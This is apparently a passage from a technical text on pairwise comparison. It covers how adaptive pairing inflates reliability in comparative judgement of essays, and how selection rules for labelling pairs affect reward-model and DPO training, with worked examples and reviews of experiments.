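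*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial with 357 portfolios of design work from 17 schools. The 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6 per cent of the possible pairs. After four Swiss rounds, the software paired portfolios whose estimated scores differed by about 0.67 points, which gave the higher-scoring portfolio roughly two-to-one odds of winning. Judges found these pairs manageable, and each judgement still provided 90 per cent as much information as one between evenly matched portfolios. The reported reliability was 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

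These figures are values of a statistic called scale separation reliability:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

Here $SD$ is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. The formula is supposed to give the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. In the portfolio trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, which gives $1 - 0.67^2/3^2 = 0.95$.

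The statistic rises whenever the estimated scores spread out, even if the spread isn't real, and matching similar items tends to produce such a spread. Suppose an essay wins six of its ten comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model gives it a score of $\ln(6/4) = 0.41$ if all its opponents have a score of 0, but 2.41 if they all have a score of 2. With random pairs, every essay is compared with a similar mix of opponents. With adaptive pairs, an average essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then compared with others that have good records, some of them also due to luck. It keeps its high score even if it wins only half of these comparisons, and it is rarely compared with the average essays that would bring its score down.

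*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which scale separation reliability (SSR) could exceed 0.8 even when the judgements were random. A school could therefore get a ranking that appears reliable from judges who chose at random.

Adaptive pairing causes the problem by making results that lead to extreme scores more likely, not by changing how the software fits the scores. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) shows that the same set of results gives the same scores whether the pairs were random or adaptive. Changing the mix of pairs also changed the scores in the earlier example where no single scale fitted. Here the bias appears even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right, although enough judgements would eventually remove it.

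### A test on English essays

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations were unrealistic, so Vitello and Bramley (2017) tested adaptive against random pairing with real examiners in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. One group judged 150 essays from an English examination for 16-year-olds in adaptively chosen pairs, and another judged them in random pairs. The adaptive group also compared 20 of the essays in nearly every possible pair, which gave a check on how far adaptive selection had stretched the scale.

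The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, but the check gave 0.82. The random study's figure was 0.70. Adaptive selection may therefore have improved reliability, but by much less than the reported figure suggested. However, the scores from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for different ones by the same pupils, although each essay had slightly fewer judgements in the random study (13.3 on average, against 14.4).

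Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed these data, correcting the scores in several ways. The table gives the standard deviation of the essays' scores. The last column is based on all the judgements combined, so it should be closest to the true value.

| Fitting method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Most common correction | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
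| Extra results, 0.3 per essay | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Extra results, 0.5 per essay | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

With a standard deviation of 4.65, judges would prefer an essay one standard deviation above average to an average one 99 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a standard deviation of 1.52. The stretching was so severe that the adaptive study alone had a higher SSR than all the judgements combined, although the combined data included more than twice as many judgements per essay.

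The correction in the last two rows gives each essay the same fraction of an extra win and an extra loss, spread evenly over all the other essays. This makes up a little for the comparisons between far-apart essays that adaptive pairing leaves out. The right fraction depends on the data. For the adaptive pairs, a fraction of 0.5 brings the spread of the scores close to that of the combined data, but for the random pairs it shrinks the scores too much.

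### The software makers' reply

The company behind the software, then called Digital Assess, had already found signs that SSR could be too high. Two teams of judges had separately ranked the same set of essays for the International Baccalaureate, an international school qualification. SSR was about 0.95, which suggested that the two sets of scores would agree almost perfectly. According to Kimbell, their correlation was only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics work, by contrast, the correlations between teams were 0.86 and 0.87, with an SSR of about 0.9. Adaptive pairing may not fully explain the essay result, because the two teams could also have valued different things. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) notes that such differences can also make SSR too high.

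Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated assessments of 100 pieces of work to find a way to correct inflated scale separation reliability (SSR). They found that SSR was too high in the first ten or so rounds, especially when judges were inconsistent. With consistent judges, adaptive selection could reach a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random selection. They recommended pairing items at least 1.5 to 2.5 points apart instead of 0.67, and not trusting SSR until every item has had 15 rounds of judging with a 1.5-point gap, or 12 with a 2.5-point gap.

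Kimbell, who had worked on the original project, put this proposal to Bramley. Bramley thought a gap of 1.5 was sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would remove the inflation. The company that now owns the software adopted the recommendations. Bramley also asked whether adaptive selection was worthwhile, given that random pairs produce a secure result after a few more rounds. Kimbell replied that adaptivity is a matter of degree, and that software can reduce it enough to control the bias while keeping some of the efficiency.

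A rough calculation suggests that little efficiency remains. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.9, the value Bramley considered realistic. Random pairs have an average $p(1-p)$ of about 0.125, half the maximum, so perfect matching could at most double the information per judgement. With a minimum gap of 1.5 points, $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.149, about a fifth more than for random pairs. With a minimum gap of 2.5, it is at most 0.070, which is worse than random. These figures assume the estimated gaps are accurate, but early in an assessment the estimates are poor and the true gaps may be smaller.

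Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, note that many researchers avoid adaptive selection because of the evidence of inflation. They analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, provided researchers require an SSR of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, a post by the makers of the adaptive software, presents this as good news for its users. But the finding concerns comparative judgement in general and doesn't show that adaptive selection reduces the number of comparisons needed.

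### When adaptive selection is safe

Inflated spread does the most harm when researchers use the same judgements both to choose the pairs and to estimate the scale's reliability. A much better check is to have a second group judge the same items independently. No More Marking's *Reliability*, guidance from another maker of judging software, calls SSR "contentious" and recommends reporting the agreement between independent groups alongside it. Splitting the judges from a single adaptive session into two halves is a weaker test, because the judgements in each half helped determine the pairs in the other. Simulations avoid the problem if researchers compare the estimated scores with the true ones, as Mikhailiuk and colleagues did for ASAP, because a stretched scale then counts as an error.

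Verhavert and colleagues suggest that adaptive selection may not be much of a problem when only the ranking matters and not the distances, though the inflated statistic can still make people too confident in the ranking. Hamilton and Tawn warn that biased scores can affect the ranking too.

Researchers can also correct the scores by simulation. Hamilton and Tawn fit a scale to the real judgements, treat it as the truth, and simulate the whole assessment 40 times with the same selection rule. If the simulated scores for an essay come out 0.8 points too high on average, they subtract 0.8 from its real score. In their tests with Swiss tournaments of 100 items and 20 rounds, this removed nearly all the bias. The correction requires knowing exactly how the software chose the pairs, and they couldn't apply it to the English essays because those details weren't available. The simulated judges in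 these tests followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the tests don't show how well the correction works when a single scale doesn't fit the judgements.

Selection rules can account for how little the early results reveal. The adaptive study of English essays began with random pairs and moved gradually to informative ones, but its scale was still badly stretched. In *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020) designed a rule that uses the uncertainty of each score when choosing pairs, as ASAP does.

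The most direct remedy is to compare new items only with items whose scores are already fixed. Computerised tests do this when they give harder questions to a student who is doing well, because the difficulty of each question was measured in earlier trials with hundreds of students. In the example of the essay that won six comparisons out of ten, the opponents would really have scores of 2, so 2.41 would be a fair estimate. An average essay that reached these opponents by luck would soon lose to them, and its score would fall.

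Verhavert and colleagues tested adaptive pair selection with 160 economics essays. Fifteen examiners first compared the essays in 2,400 mostly random pairs. The researchers then took out 20 essays, fixed the scores of the other 140, and had examiners place the 20 back on the scale using ten adaptively chosen comparisons per essay. The new scores of the 20 essays had a standard deviation of 2.23, close to the 2.15 in the original scale. But when the researchers fixed the 140 scores using only the first eight or so comparisons per essay, the standard deviation of the 20 was 3.40, because the 140 reference scores were too spread out and this made the new scores too spread out as well.

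In a simulation of the same design, new items reached an average reliability of 0.93 after 20 comparisons each, while mostly random pairing reached 0.77. These comparison counts exclude the judgements needed to build the reference set. In the essay study, building it took 2,400 judgements, while placing the 20 essays took only 200. The method is therefore worthwhile when an examination board can reuse one set of reference essays for many new ones, but much less so when every assessment needs a new set.

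## Rules for choosing pairs to train a reward model

In psychophysics, every item has its own score, and a judgement is most informative about the gap between two items when each is equally likely to be chosen. A reward model calculates its scores from features that many answers share, so a label is useful only if it narrows down the weights on those features. Labelling a pair of answers that are equally likely to be preferred may not do that.

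### What a label reveals about the weights

With fixed features, the Fisher information in one judgement is a matrix:

$$I = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the list of differences between the two answers' features, and $p$ is the probability of choosing the first answer. The outer product $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ is a square table of the products of every two entries in that list. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) concludes from this formula that the two answers in a good pair have very different features, and that it is uncertain which one will be chosen.

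Thurstone's problem is the special case in which each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. Every $\Delta\phi$ then contains a 1, a −1 and zeros, so its length is the same for every pair and only $p(1-p)$ distinguishes one pair from another.

With shared features, the size of $\Delta\phi$ varies a great deal from pair to pair. Two answers that differ by a comma have almost the same features, so raters split evenly and the model learns almost nothing from their labels. Language models often produce such near-copies, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). If all the answers to a prompt are near-copies, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* warns that some weights may be impossible to learn from any number of comparisons.

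The simplest example has one feature with a weight of 1. If the answers differ by $x$ on this feature, the better one leads by $x$ points, and a label gives $x^2p(1-p)$ of information about the weight.

| Difference $x$ | Better answer wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

A label gives the most information when $x\tanh(x/2) = 2$, which gives $x \approx 2.4$. A label on that pair gives about 176 times as much information as one on the nearly even pair in the first row. A different weight moves the peak to a different $x$, but the better answer still wins 92 per cent of the time there.

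With several weights, an even split can be very informative if large differences cancel out. In the earlier example, citing a source had a weight of 1.5 and each extra hundred words a weight of −0.5, so an answer with a source and 300 extra words ties with one that has neither. Labels on this pair show how much extra length raters will accept in return for a source. They can't determine the two weights separately, because each pair gives information about only one combination of them.

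### Six rules and the pairs they favour

A program usually uses a selection rule to score a pool of unlabelled pairs, sends the best ones to raters, retrains the reward model on their labels and repeats the process. In the table, hats mark the current model's predictions. Two of the rules need an ensemble of $K$ reward models. Model $k$ predicts a score gap $\Delta_k$ and a probability $p_k$, and bars mark averages over the ensemble. $H$ is the entropy from the first row, and the sums in the last two rows run over all the pairs in a batch.

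| Rule | Quantity to maximise | Pairs it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $-\hat p\log\hat p-(1-\hat p)\log(1-\hat p)$ | Predicted splits near 50–50, including near-copies |
| Largest predicted difference | $\lvert\hat r_1-\hat r_2\rvert$ | The predicted best answer against the predicted worst |
| Ensemble disagreement | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)^2$ | Pairs whose score gap varies most between models |
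| Mutual information (BALD) | $H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$ | Pairs for which different models confidently predict different winners |
| Feature spread | $\det\sum\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ | Very different answers that differ in varied ways |
| D-optimal, last layer | $\det\sum\hat p(1-\hat p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ | Very different answers without an obvious winner |

Four candidate pairs, described by the same two features, show how much the rules' choices can differ. The developer can label only two of the pairs.

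| Pair | How the first answer differs | First answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 words longer | 49% |
| Q | Has a source, 300 words longer | 50% |
| R | Has a source, same length | 82% |
| S | Has a source, 600 words shorter | 99% |

Entropy selects P and Q, which give an information matrix with a determinant of 0.0006. The largest predicted difference selects R and S (0.058), feature spread selects Q and S (0.22), and D-optimal design selects Q and R (0.34). D-optimal design has the highest determinant because it is defined to maximise it. With many labels, split equally between the two chosen pairs, the region of plausible weights would be about 23 times as large under entropy as under D-optimal design.

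Choosing the pair with the largest predicted difference makes more sense for a developer who mainly wants to find very good answers, and it can also reveal where the reward model is confident but wrong. Otherwise it seems a poor choice, because the model already predicts a clear winner. Some developers want training pairs with a strong contrast between the answers. For this purpose, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) proposes "active delta learning" rules, following earlier work that paired answers from a small and a large model of the same family.

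Ensemble disagreement, the idea behind Christiano and colleagues' early experiments, estimates how uncertain the score gap is. The form given here, from Liu and colleagues' statistical survey, ignores whether that uncertainty affects the winner. In the earlier example of expected information gain, the gap between A and B was as uncertain as the gap between C and D, so this rule would rank the two pairs equally. But judging A against B was expected to give about twelve times as much information, because C was almost certain to beat D.

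BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, does take this into account. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced it as the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, also called expected information gain. It is the overall uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew which model was right. If every model predicts 50 per cent, the result is zero. If half predict 10 per cent and half 90, it is 0.53 bits. Entropy is the same in both cases, whereas BALD is higher when the uncertainty comes from conflicting hypotheses, as *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) explains.

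D-optimal design approximates the same goal without an ensemble. If the remaining uncertainty about the weights follows a normal distribution, maximising the determinant of the information matrix also minimises the entropy of that distribution. The calculation should include the information from earlier labels, or the new labels may duplicate it. Shen and colleagues call this version "past-aware".

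Finding the best batch exactly would mean comparing far too many combinations of pairs. Shen and colleagues instead calculate how much the determinant for the whole pool would fall if each pair counted slightly less, then select the pairs that matter most. Up to a constant, a pair's score is

$$\hat p(1-\hat p)\,\Delta\phi^\top M^{-1}\Delta\phi,$$

where $M$ is the information matrix for the whole pool. Pairs score highly if their answers differ in ways that are rare in the pool. Because the program scores each pair separately, it can still select two pairs that teach the same thing.

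Shen and colleagues used each rule to choose pairs for learning a reward with two peaks on a flat map. The entropy rule mostly paired points of similar reward, and its choices looked much like random selection. The largest-difference rule paired extreme points with many others. D-optimal design often paired several points with one common anchor, while covering the map widely.

All the formulas that use $\Delta\phi$ treat the features as fixed, although training usually changes them. Applying the formulas to the network's last layer is therefore an approximation, and Liu and colleagues note that its quality for deep networks has not been fully studied. Shen and colleagues add that it depends on the features already being informative. If no feature encodes whether a dose is correct, two answers that differ only in the dose will have nearly identical features.

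### Getting the winner right

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that standard design criteria depend only on the width of the confidence intervals, not on where they lie. D-optimal design reduces the joint uncertainty about all the weights, and the related G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty about any pair's score gap. If the estimated gap for one pair is 3 ± 2, the winner is clear because the interval excludes zero. If the gap for another is 0.2 ± 0.5, the interval is much narrower but includes zero, so the winner is still in doubt.

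Their alternative divides the uncertainty about each pair's gap by the size of the gap. In their notation, $z$ is a pair's feature difference, $\theta$ the true weights, and $\lambda$ the share of labels that each pair receives. The best allocation solves

$$\min_\lambda \max_z \frac{\sqrt{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1} z}}{\lvert z^\top\theta\rvert},$$

where $H_\lambda$ is the average information per label. The numerator is proportional to the width of the interval and the denominator is its distance from zero. Since nobody knows the true weights in advance, the program estimates them in rounds and drops pairs from the list once their winners are clear. It can still request labels on those pairs if they help to settle others.

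Zhao and Jun also give a simpler rule, which always selects the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{half-width of the interval} - \lvert\text{estimated gap}\rvert.$$

This gives −1 for the first pair above and 0.3 for the second, so the program selects the second for comparison. The rule also tends to avoid pairs of near-copies, because when two answers have almost the same features, both the gap and the uncertainty about it are small.

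The new rule can save many labels. Zhao and Jun consider $d$ pairs that each depend on a separate weight. The gap is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number $\varepsilon$. A rule based only on widths keeps spreading its labels over all the pairs and needs roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while the new rule needs roughly $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. If $d$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. In real reward models the pairs share weights, so a label on one pair also helps with others and the saving should be smaller.

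Their guarantee faces a problem similar to the one in adaptive essay marking, because the statistical bound requires pairs chosen without looking at their labels. The full method therefore has raters judge all the selected pairs again at the end and fits the final model to the new labels. The simpler rule skips this step.

Zhao and Jun's goal is also debatable. They want the model to predict every winner correctly, so a gap of 0.01 between two answers' scores matters as much as a gap of 3. But a developer may not care which of two nearly equal answers scores higher.

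### Choosing pairs for the final system

BALD has a similar problem, according to *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), because information about a model's parameters may not improve the predictions that matter. For example, BALD could use many labels to learn which Latin verse raters prefer, even though the AI system will rarely write any.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* therefore judges a selection rule by the final AI system. The paper considers systems trained with DPO and asks how far they fall short of the best possible one, counting both people's preferences and the penalty for drift. With $n$ labels, the shortfall is at most a constant times

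$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(I(\theta)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how well the chosen pairs cover the directions in which the system's parameters could change, and the dagger marks a form of inverse. $I(\theta)$ measures how strongly each change would alter what the system writes. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the entries on the diagonal. The paper also proves that no other training method can improve on this expression by more than a constant factor on average, so it is a natural quantity to minimise.

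For example, suppose a system has two parameters, and each available pair gives information about only one of them. The system's answers are nine times as sensitive to the first parameter as to the second. If a share $s$ of the labels goes to the first, the shortfall is proportional to

$$\frac{9}{s} + \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

The shortfall is smallest at $s = 0.75$, where it equals 16. D-optimal design would divide the labels equally, because it gives both parameters the same importance. The shortfall would then be 20, so the developer would need 25 per cent more labels for the same result.

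The best selection depends on the final system, which doesn't exist yet. The paper uses the starting model instead and proves that this works well if training doesn't change the system much. A developer can then choose all the pairs before collecting any labels, which suits annotation contracts that deliver labels in one batch. Before training, DPO assigns every answer the same score, so every predicted split is even and $p(1-p)$ doesn't affect the selection. The method can therefore select pairs with an obvious winner, as feature spread does.

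Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model affects the final system. Neither theory covers raters whose choices don't fit a single scale.

### When the chosen pairs change the scale

When no single scale fits raters' choices, the fitted scores depend on the mix of pairs, as in the earlier example with proportions of 73, 73 and 60 per cent. Changing the mix can even reverse the ranking.

Xing's three-answer example shows how. Raters favour A over B and A over C with log odds of $\varepsilon$, and B over C with log odds of $5\varepsilon$. Suppose they judge B against C $w$ times as often as each other pair. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately a weighted least-squares fit to the log odds. With C's score set to zero, the scores satisfy

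$$(r_A-r_B)+r_A = 2\varepsilon, \qquad (r_B-r_A)+w\,r_B = -\varepsilon+5w\varepsilon.$$

Solving these equations gives

$$r_A=\frac{1+7w}{1+2w}\,\varepsilon, \qquad r_B=\frac{10w}{1+2w}\,\varepsilon, \qquad r_A-r_B=\frac{1-3w}{1+2w}\,\varepsilon.$$

| Judgements of B against C, compared with each other pair | A's score | B's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many | 3.38ε | 4.76ε | B |
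| The same number | 2.67ε | 3.33ε | B |
| One third as many | 2.00ε | 2.00ε | Tie |
| One tenth as many | 1.42ε | 0.83ε | A |

The reward model ranks A first if raters compare B with C less than a third as often as they compare each of the other two pairs. The threshold is one third when the log odds are small. It rises to about 0.54 with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, where raters prefer A to B 60–40, A to C 60–40 and B to C 88–12.

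Suppose two developers start from the same equal sample. One uses the entropy rule, which keeps selecting A and B because their fitted scores are closest, and A eventually overtakes B. The other uses the largest-difference rule, which keeps selecting B and C, so B stays ahead. Both developers could collect unlimited labels from the same raters and still disagree about the best answer.

The entropy rule gives the majority's ranking here but distorts the distances. As the number of labels on A and B grows, A's fitted lead over C approaches $3.5\varepsilon$, although raters' choices imply a lead of only $\varepsilon$. RLHF would then push the system from C towards A much harder than those choices justify.

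Mixed groups of raters cause the same instability. In one example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, half the raters value answers A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4. If C makes up 2 per cent of the sampled answers, and A and B share the rest equally, training ranks B first. If C makes up 4 per cent, training ranks A first. The paper also estimates, from a survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car, how much different political groups value each possible response. With these estimates, a moderate change in how often each response appeared as an alternative changed which one ranked first.

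Even adding a copy of an answer can change which answer scores highest. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes three groups of raters whose combined choices favour A over B and B over C 64 per cent of the time, and C over A 55 per cent of the time. If every pair is equally common, A has the highest average win rate and the top score. Adding an exact copy of C puts B first, because B usually beats C and is now compared with it twice as often. A selection rule that avoids near-copies would prevent some of these reversals.

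The model can also be a source of error. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with true scores of 2, 3 and 1 for three answers. The AI system has only one adjustable parameter, so DPO can only give the answers scores of $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0, respectively. If nearly all the labels compare the first answer with the third, $\alpha$ is positive and the second answer, which is the best, gets the lowest score. If all three pairs have equal numbers of labels, $\alpha$ is negative and the second answer gets the highest score. Real systems have billions of parameters, but they also have to represent scores for far more possible answers.

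A developer can correct for selection by weighting the labels. If the program shows one pair four times as often as another, each label for the first pair can count a quarter as much. Training then targets the same scores as it would with an equal sample, although the large weights on rarely shown pairs make the result noisier. This works only if every pair has some chance of selection. The correction also keeps any errors that equal sampling causes, such as ranking B above the better answer in Xing's example.

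### Pairs that raters cannot judge

In the earlier example of two medical answers, most raters missed a wrong dose and the correct answer won only 55 per cent of the time. The entropy rule would rank this pair among the best to label. Further labels would keep the predicted split near even, so the rule could keep selecting the same pair.

BALD would eventually stop selecting the pair, because its score would fall to zero once all the models in the ensemble predicted 55 per cent. But the models would have learned a gap of 0.2 points and nothing about the dose. Zhao and Jun's rule could waste more labels here, because it concentrates on pairs whose winner is unclear, whether the answers are close or raters are missing something.

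Robotics researchers ran into a related problem when they asked people to compare robot behaviours. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2020) observes that earlier methods chose the questions whose answers the robot could least predict, without considering whether a person could answer them. It proposes choosing questions by information gain, which balances the robot's uncertainty against the person's. This avoids pairs that the model predicts people will find difficult. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair counts as difficult only when its scores are close. If the predicted scores of the two medical answers are far apart, the question counts as easy, however well hidden the error is.

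The program can also choose who judges each pair. If rater $j$ has reliability $\beta_j$, the information in that rater's label is

$$\beta_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top,$$

where $p_j$ is the rater's own probability of choosing the first answer. For an evenly matched pair, a label from someone with a reliability of 2 is worth four labels from someone with a reliability of 1. Liu and colleagues describe methods that select the pair and the rater together, but warn that many of them assume a rater is equally reliable on every subject. A pharmacist would probably notice the wrong dose, but might be no better than anyone else at judging computer code.

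## Experiments on pair selection in reward learning

Selection rules have a mixed record against random selection, starting with the experiments of Christiano and colleagues on simulated robots and Atari games. Their program trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. To test this rule, the researchers repeated the training with random pairs, replacing the human contractors with a program that knew the true reward and supplied 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random. The researchers called their rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by the expected value of the answers instead.

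The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the program collected them all at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. On Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) applied active pair selection to language models in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They trained with DPO and chose pairs using both the model's uncertainty about what to write and the size of the difference it predicts between two answers. Later researchers tested these criteria separately and together.

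### Simulated robots and traffic

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained systems from recordings of earlier behaviour. They first checked whether the standard tasks could test a reward model. On many of them, a system did about as well when the researchers set every reward to zero or the same constant. They kept five tasks on which this made performance clearly worse.

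A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels. The table gives average scores over three runs, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a system trained on the true reward scores 100. In the last column, the ensemble is replaced by dropout, which gets varied predictions from a single network by switching off random parts of it.

| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement |
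|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement beat random pairs on all five tasks, but in their own figures it did worse than random pairs on the traffic task. The kitchen scores are hard to interpret because even the true reward earned a raw score of only 0.3 there, so a small change looks large. The clearest lesson is that a selection rule is limited by the uncertainty estimate it uses, since the same disagreement rule lost to random pairs on four of the five tasks when it used dropout instead of an ensemble.

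Adikari and colleagues ran a smaller test in their work on teachers who disagree. Using a simulated running robot and scripted teachers, they compared random pairs with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as they needed. Over five runs, the uncertain pairs did consistently but only slightly better. The length of the clips made more difference. With 300 questions per teacher, clips of a single step taught the system quickly at first, but progress soon levelled off, while clips of 50 steps led to better final performance. They kept random selection as their default.

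### Reward models for AI answers

The most favourable results for D-optimal design come from Shen and colleagues, who compared eight selection methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing "golden" reward model supplied the labels. Their reward models were small networks that took a language model's embedding of the prompt and answer as input, so retraining on 10,000 labels took a few minutes.

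In each round, the program drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, formed a pool of 20,000 pairs, and chose between 125 and 1,000 of them to label, at most 5 per cent of the pool. The researchers then tested the trained model on new prompts with 500 answers each. They measured how closely its ranking of the answers matched the golden model's, and how highly the golden model scored the trained model's top answer.

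Over five runs, D-optimal design did better than the other methods on both measures, and its results varied less from run to run. The other methods included rules based on entropy and on the largest predicted difference, which correspond to the two halves of Muldrew's approach. D-optimal design worked best in small batches with frequent retraining, while batch size had no clear effect on the other methods. The paper doesn't report how many labels D-optimal design saves compared with random pairs, so a developer can't use it to estimate the money saved.

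Shen and colleagues also let the program pair answers to different prompts. In most cases this made labelling more efficient for every method, and it helped the entropy rule most. This is probably because two answers to the same prompt with nearly equal scores are often almost identical, while answers to different prompts can have equal scores and still differ in many features. It is unclear whether people could supply such labels. A golden reward model can compare a recipe with medical advice by subtracting their scores, but a person may not know what it means to prefer one to the other.

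Zhao and Jun used human labels to test their simpler rule, which selects pairs whose winner is still in doubt. They hid the labels in Anthropic's dataset and revealed each one only when a rule selected that pair. The reward model was a single layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model, and each batch had 50 pairs. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, the reward model predicted human choices on unseen pairs better when trained on pairs selected by their rule than on pairs selected at random or by four other methods.

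D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving, while a rule that chose the pairs closest to an even split started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design not using the labels. This explanation is puzzling because their formula for D-optimal design includes probabilities from the fitted model, which depend on the labels.

They also had the trained models pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and scored the picks with two other reward models. They report the new rule's improvement over each baseline as a percentage of that baseline's gain over a random pick. If a random answer scores 10 on average, a baseline's pick 12 and the new rule's pick 12.2, the improvement is 10 per cent. The new rule scored higher than all five baselines under both scoring models, but its lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence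 intervals included zero.

In a synthetic test, the rule that seeks even splits was by far the worst. Zhao and Jun ran this test on 100 artificial pairs, using their full method instead of the simpler rule. The 40 hardest pairs all gave information about much the same combination of weights. The even-split rule used most of its labels on those pairs, which left too little information about the other weights to predict the winners of many easy pairs with confidence. The researchers built the pool to have this structure, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real data, but the test shows how a rule can fail by repeatedly choosing pairs that give similar information.

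### Choosing data for DPO

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* proposes and tests a rule for choosing all the pairs before anyone labels them. In simulations with 200 prompts and 16 answers each, the rule reduced the final system's shortfall by 4 to 44 per cent compared with an earlier optimal-design method. Pairing answers in proportion to how often the starting model would write them did badly, and developers do much the same when they sample two answers from a model and send them to a rater.

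The paper then trains small language models in two tests. In the first, a sentiment classifier supplied the reward for film reviews, and the budget was only 175 labels. Choosing 175 prompts out of 1,000, or one pair out of the 28 possible among eight answers, gave a better balance between reward and drift than taking arbitrary ones. However, the arbitrary baseline was the first 175 comparisons on the list, which is less reliable than a fresh random sample for each run. In the second test, the rule chose from 160,800 pairs that already had human labels, and GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting system's answers more often than those of a system trained on arbitrary pairs. The difference was still visible at the larger of the two budgets reported in detail, where both systems used 60 per cent of the pool and so shared at least a third of their training pairs.

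Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose prompts instead of pairs. For each prompt, a language model writes several answers, and a reward model predicts the probability $p$ that each answer would beat each of the others. These probabilities always average one half, so their variance is the average of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$. The variance is 0.0025 if every pair splits 55–45 and 0.2025 if every pair splits 95–5. Choosing prompts with high variance therefore favours those whose answers clearly differ in quality. They prove that a prompt with very low variance can produce only a small change in the model trained with DPO.

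The researchers trained two language models on half of the prompts from each of two datasets. The table gives the win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length.

| Language model | Prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
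| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

High-variance prompts outperformed random ones in every comparison, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. However, the same reward model measured the variance and supplied the labels, marking the answer it scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. The variance therefore indicated in advance how clear each label would be.

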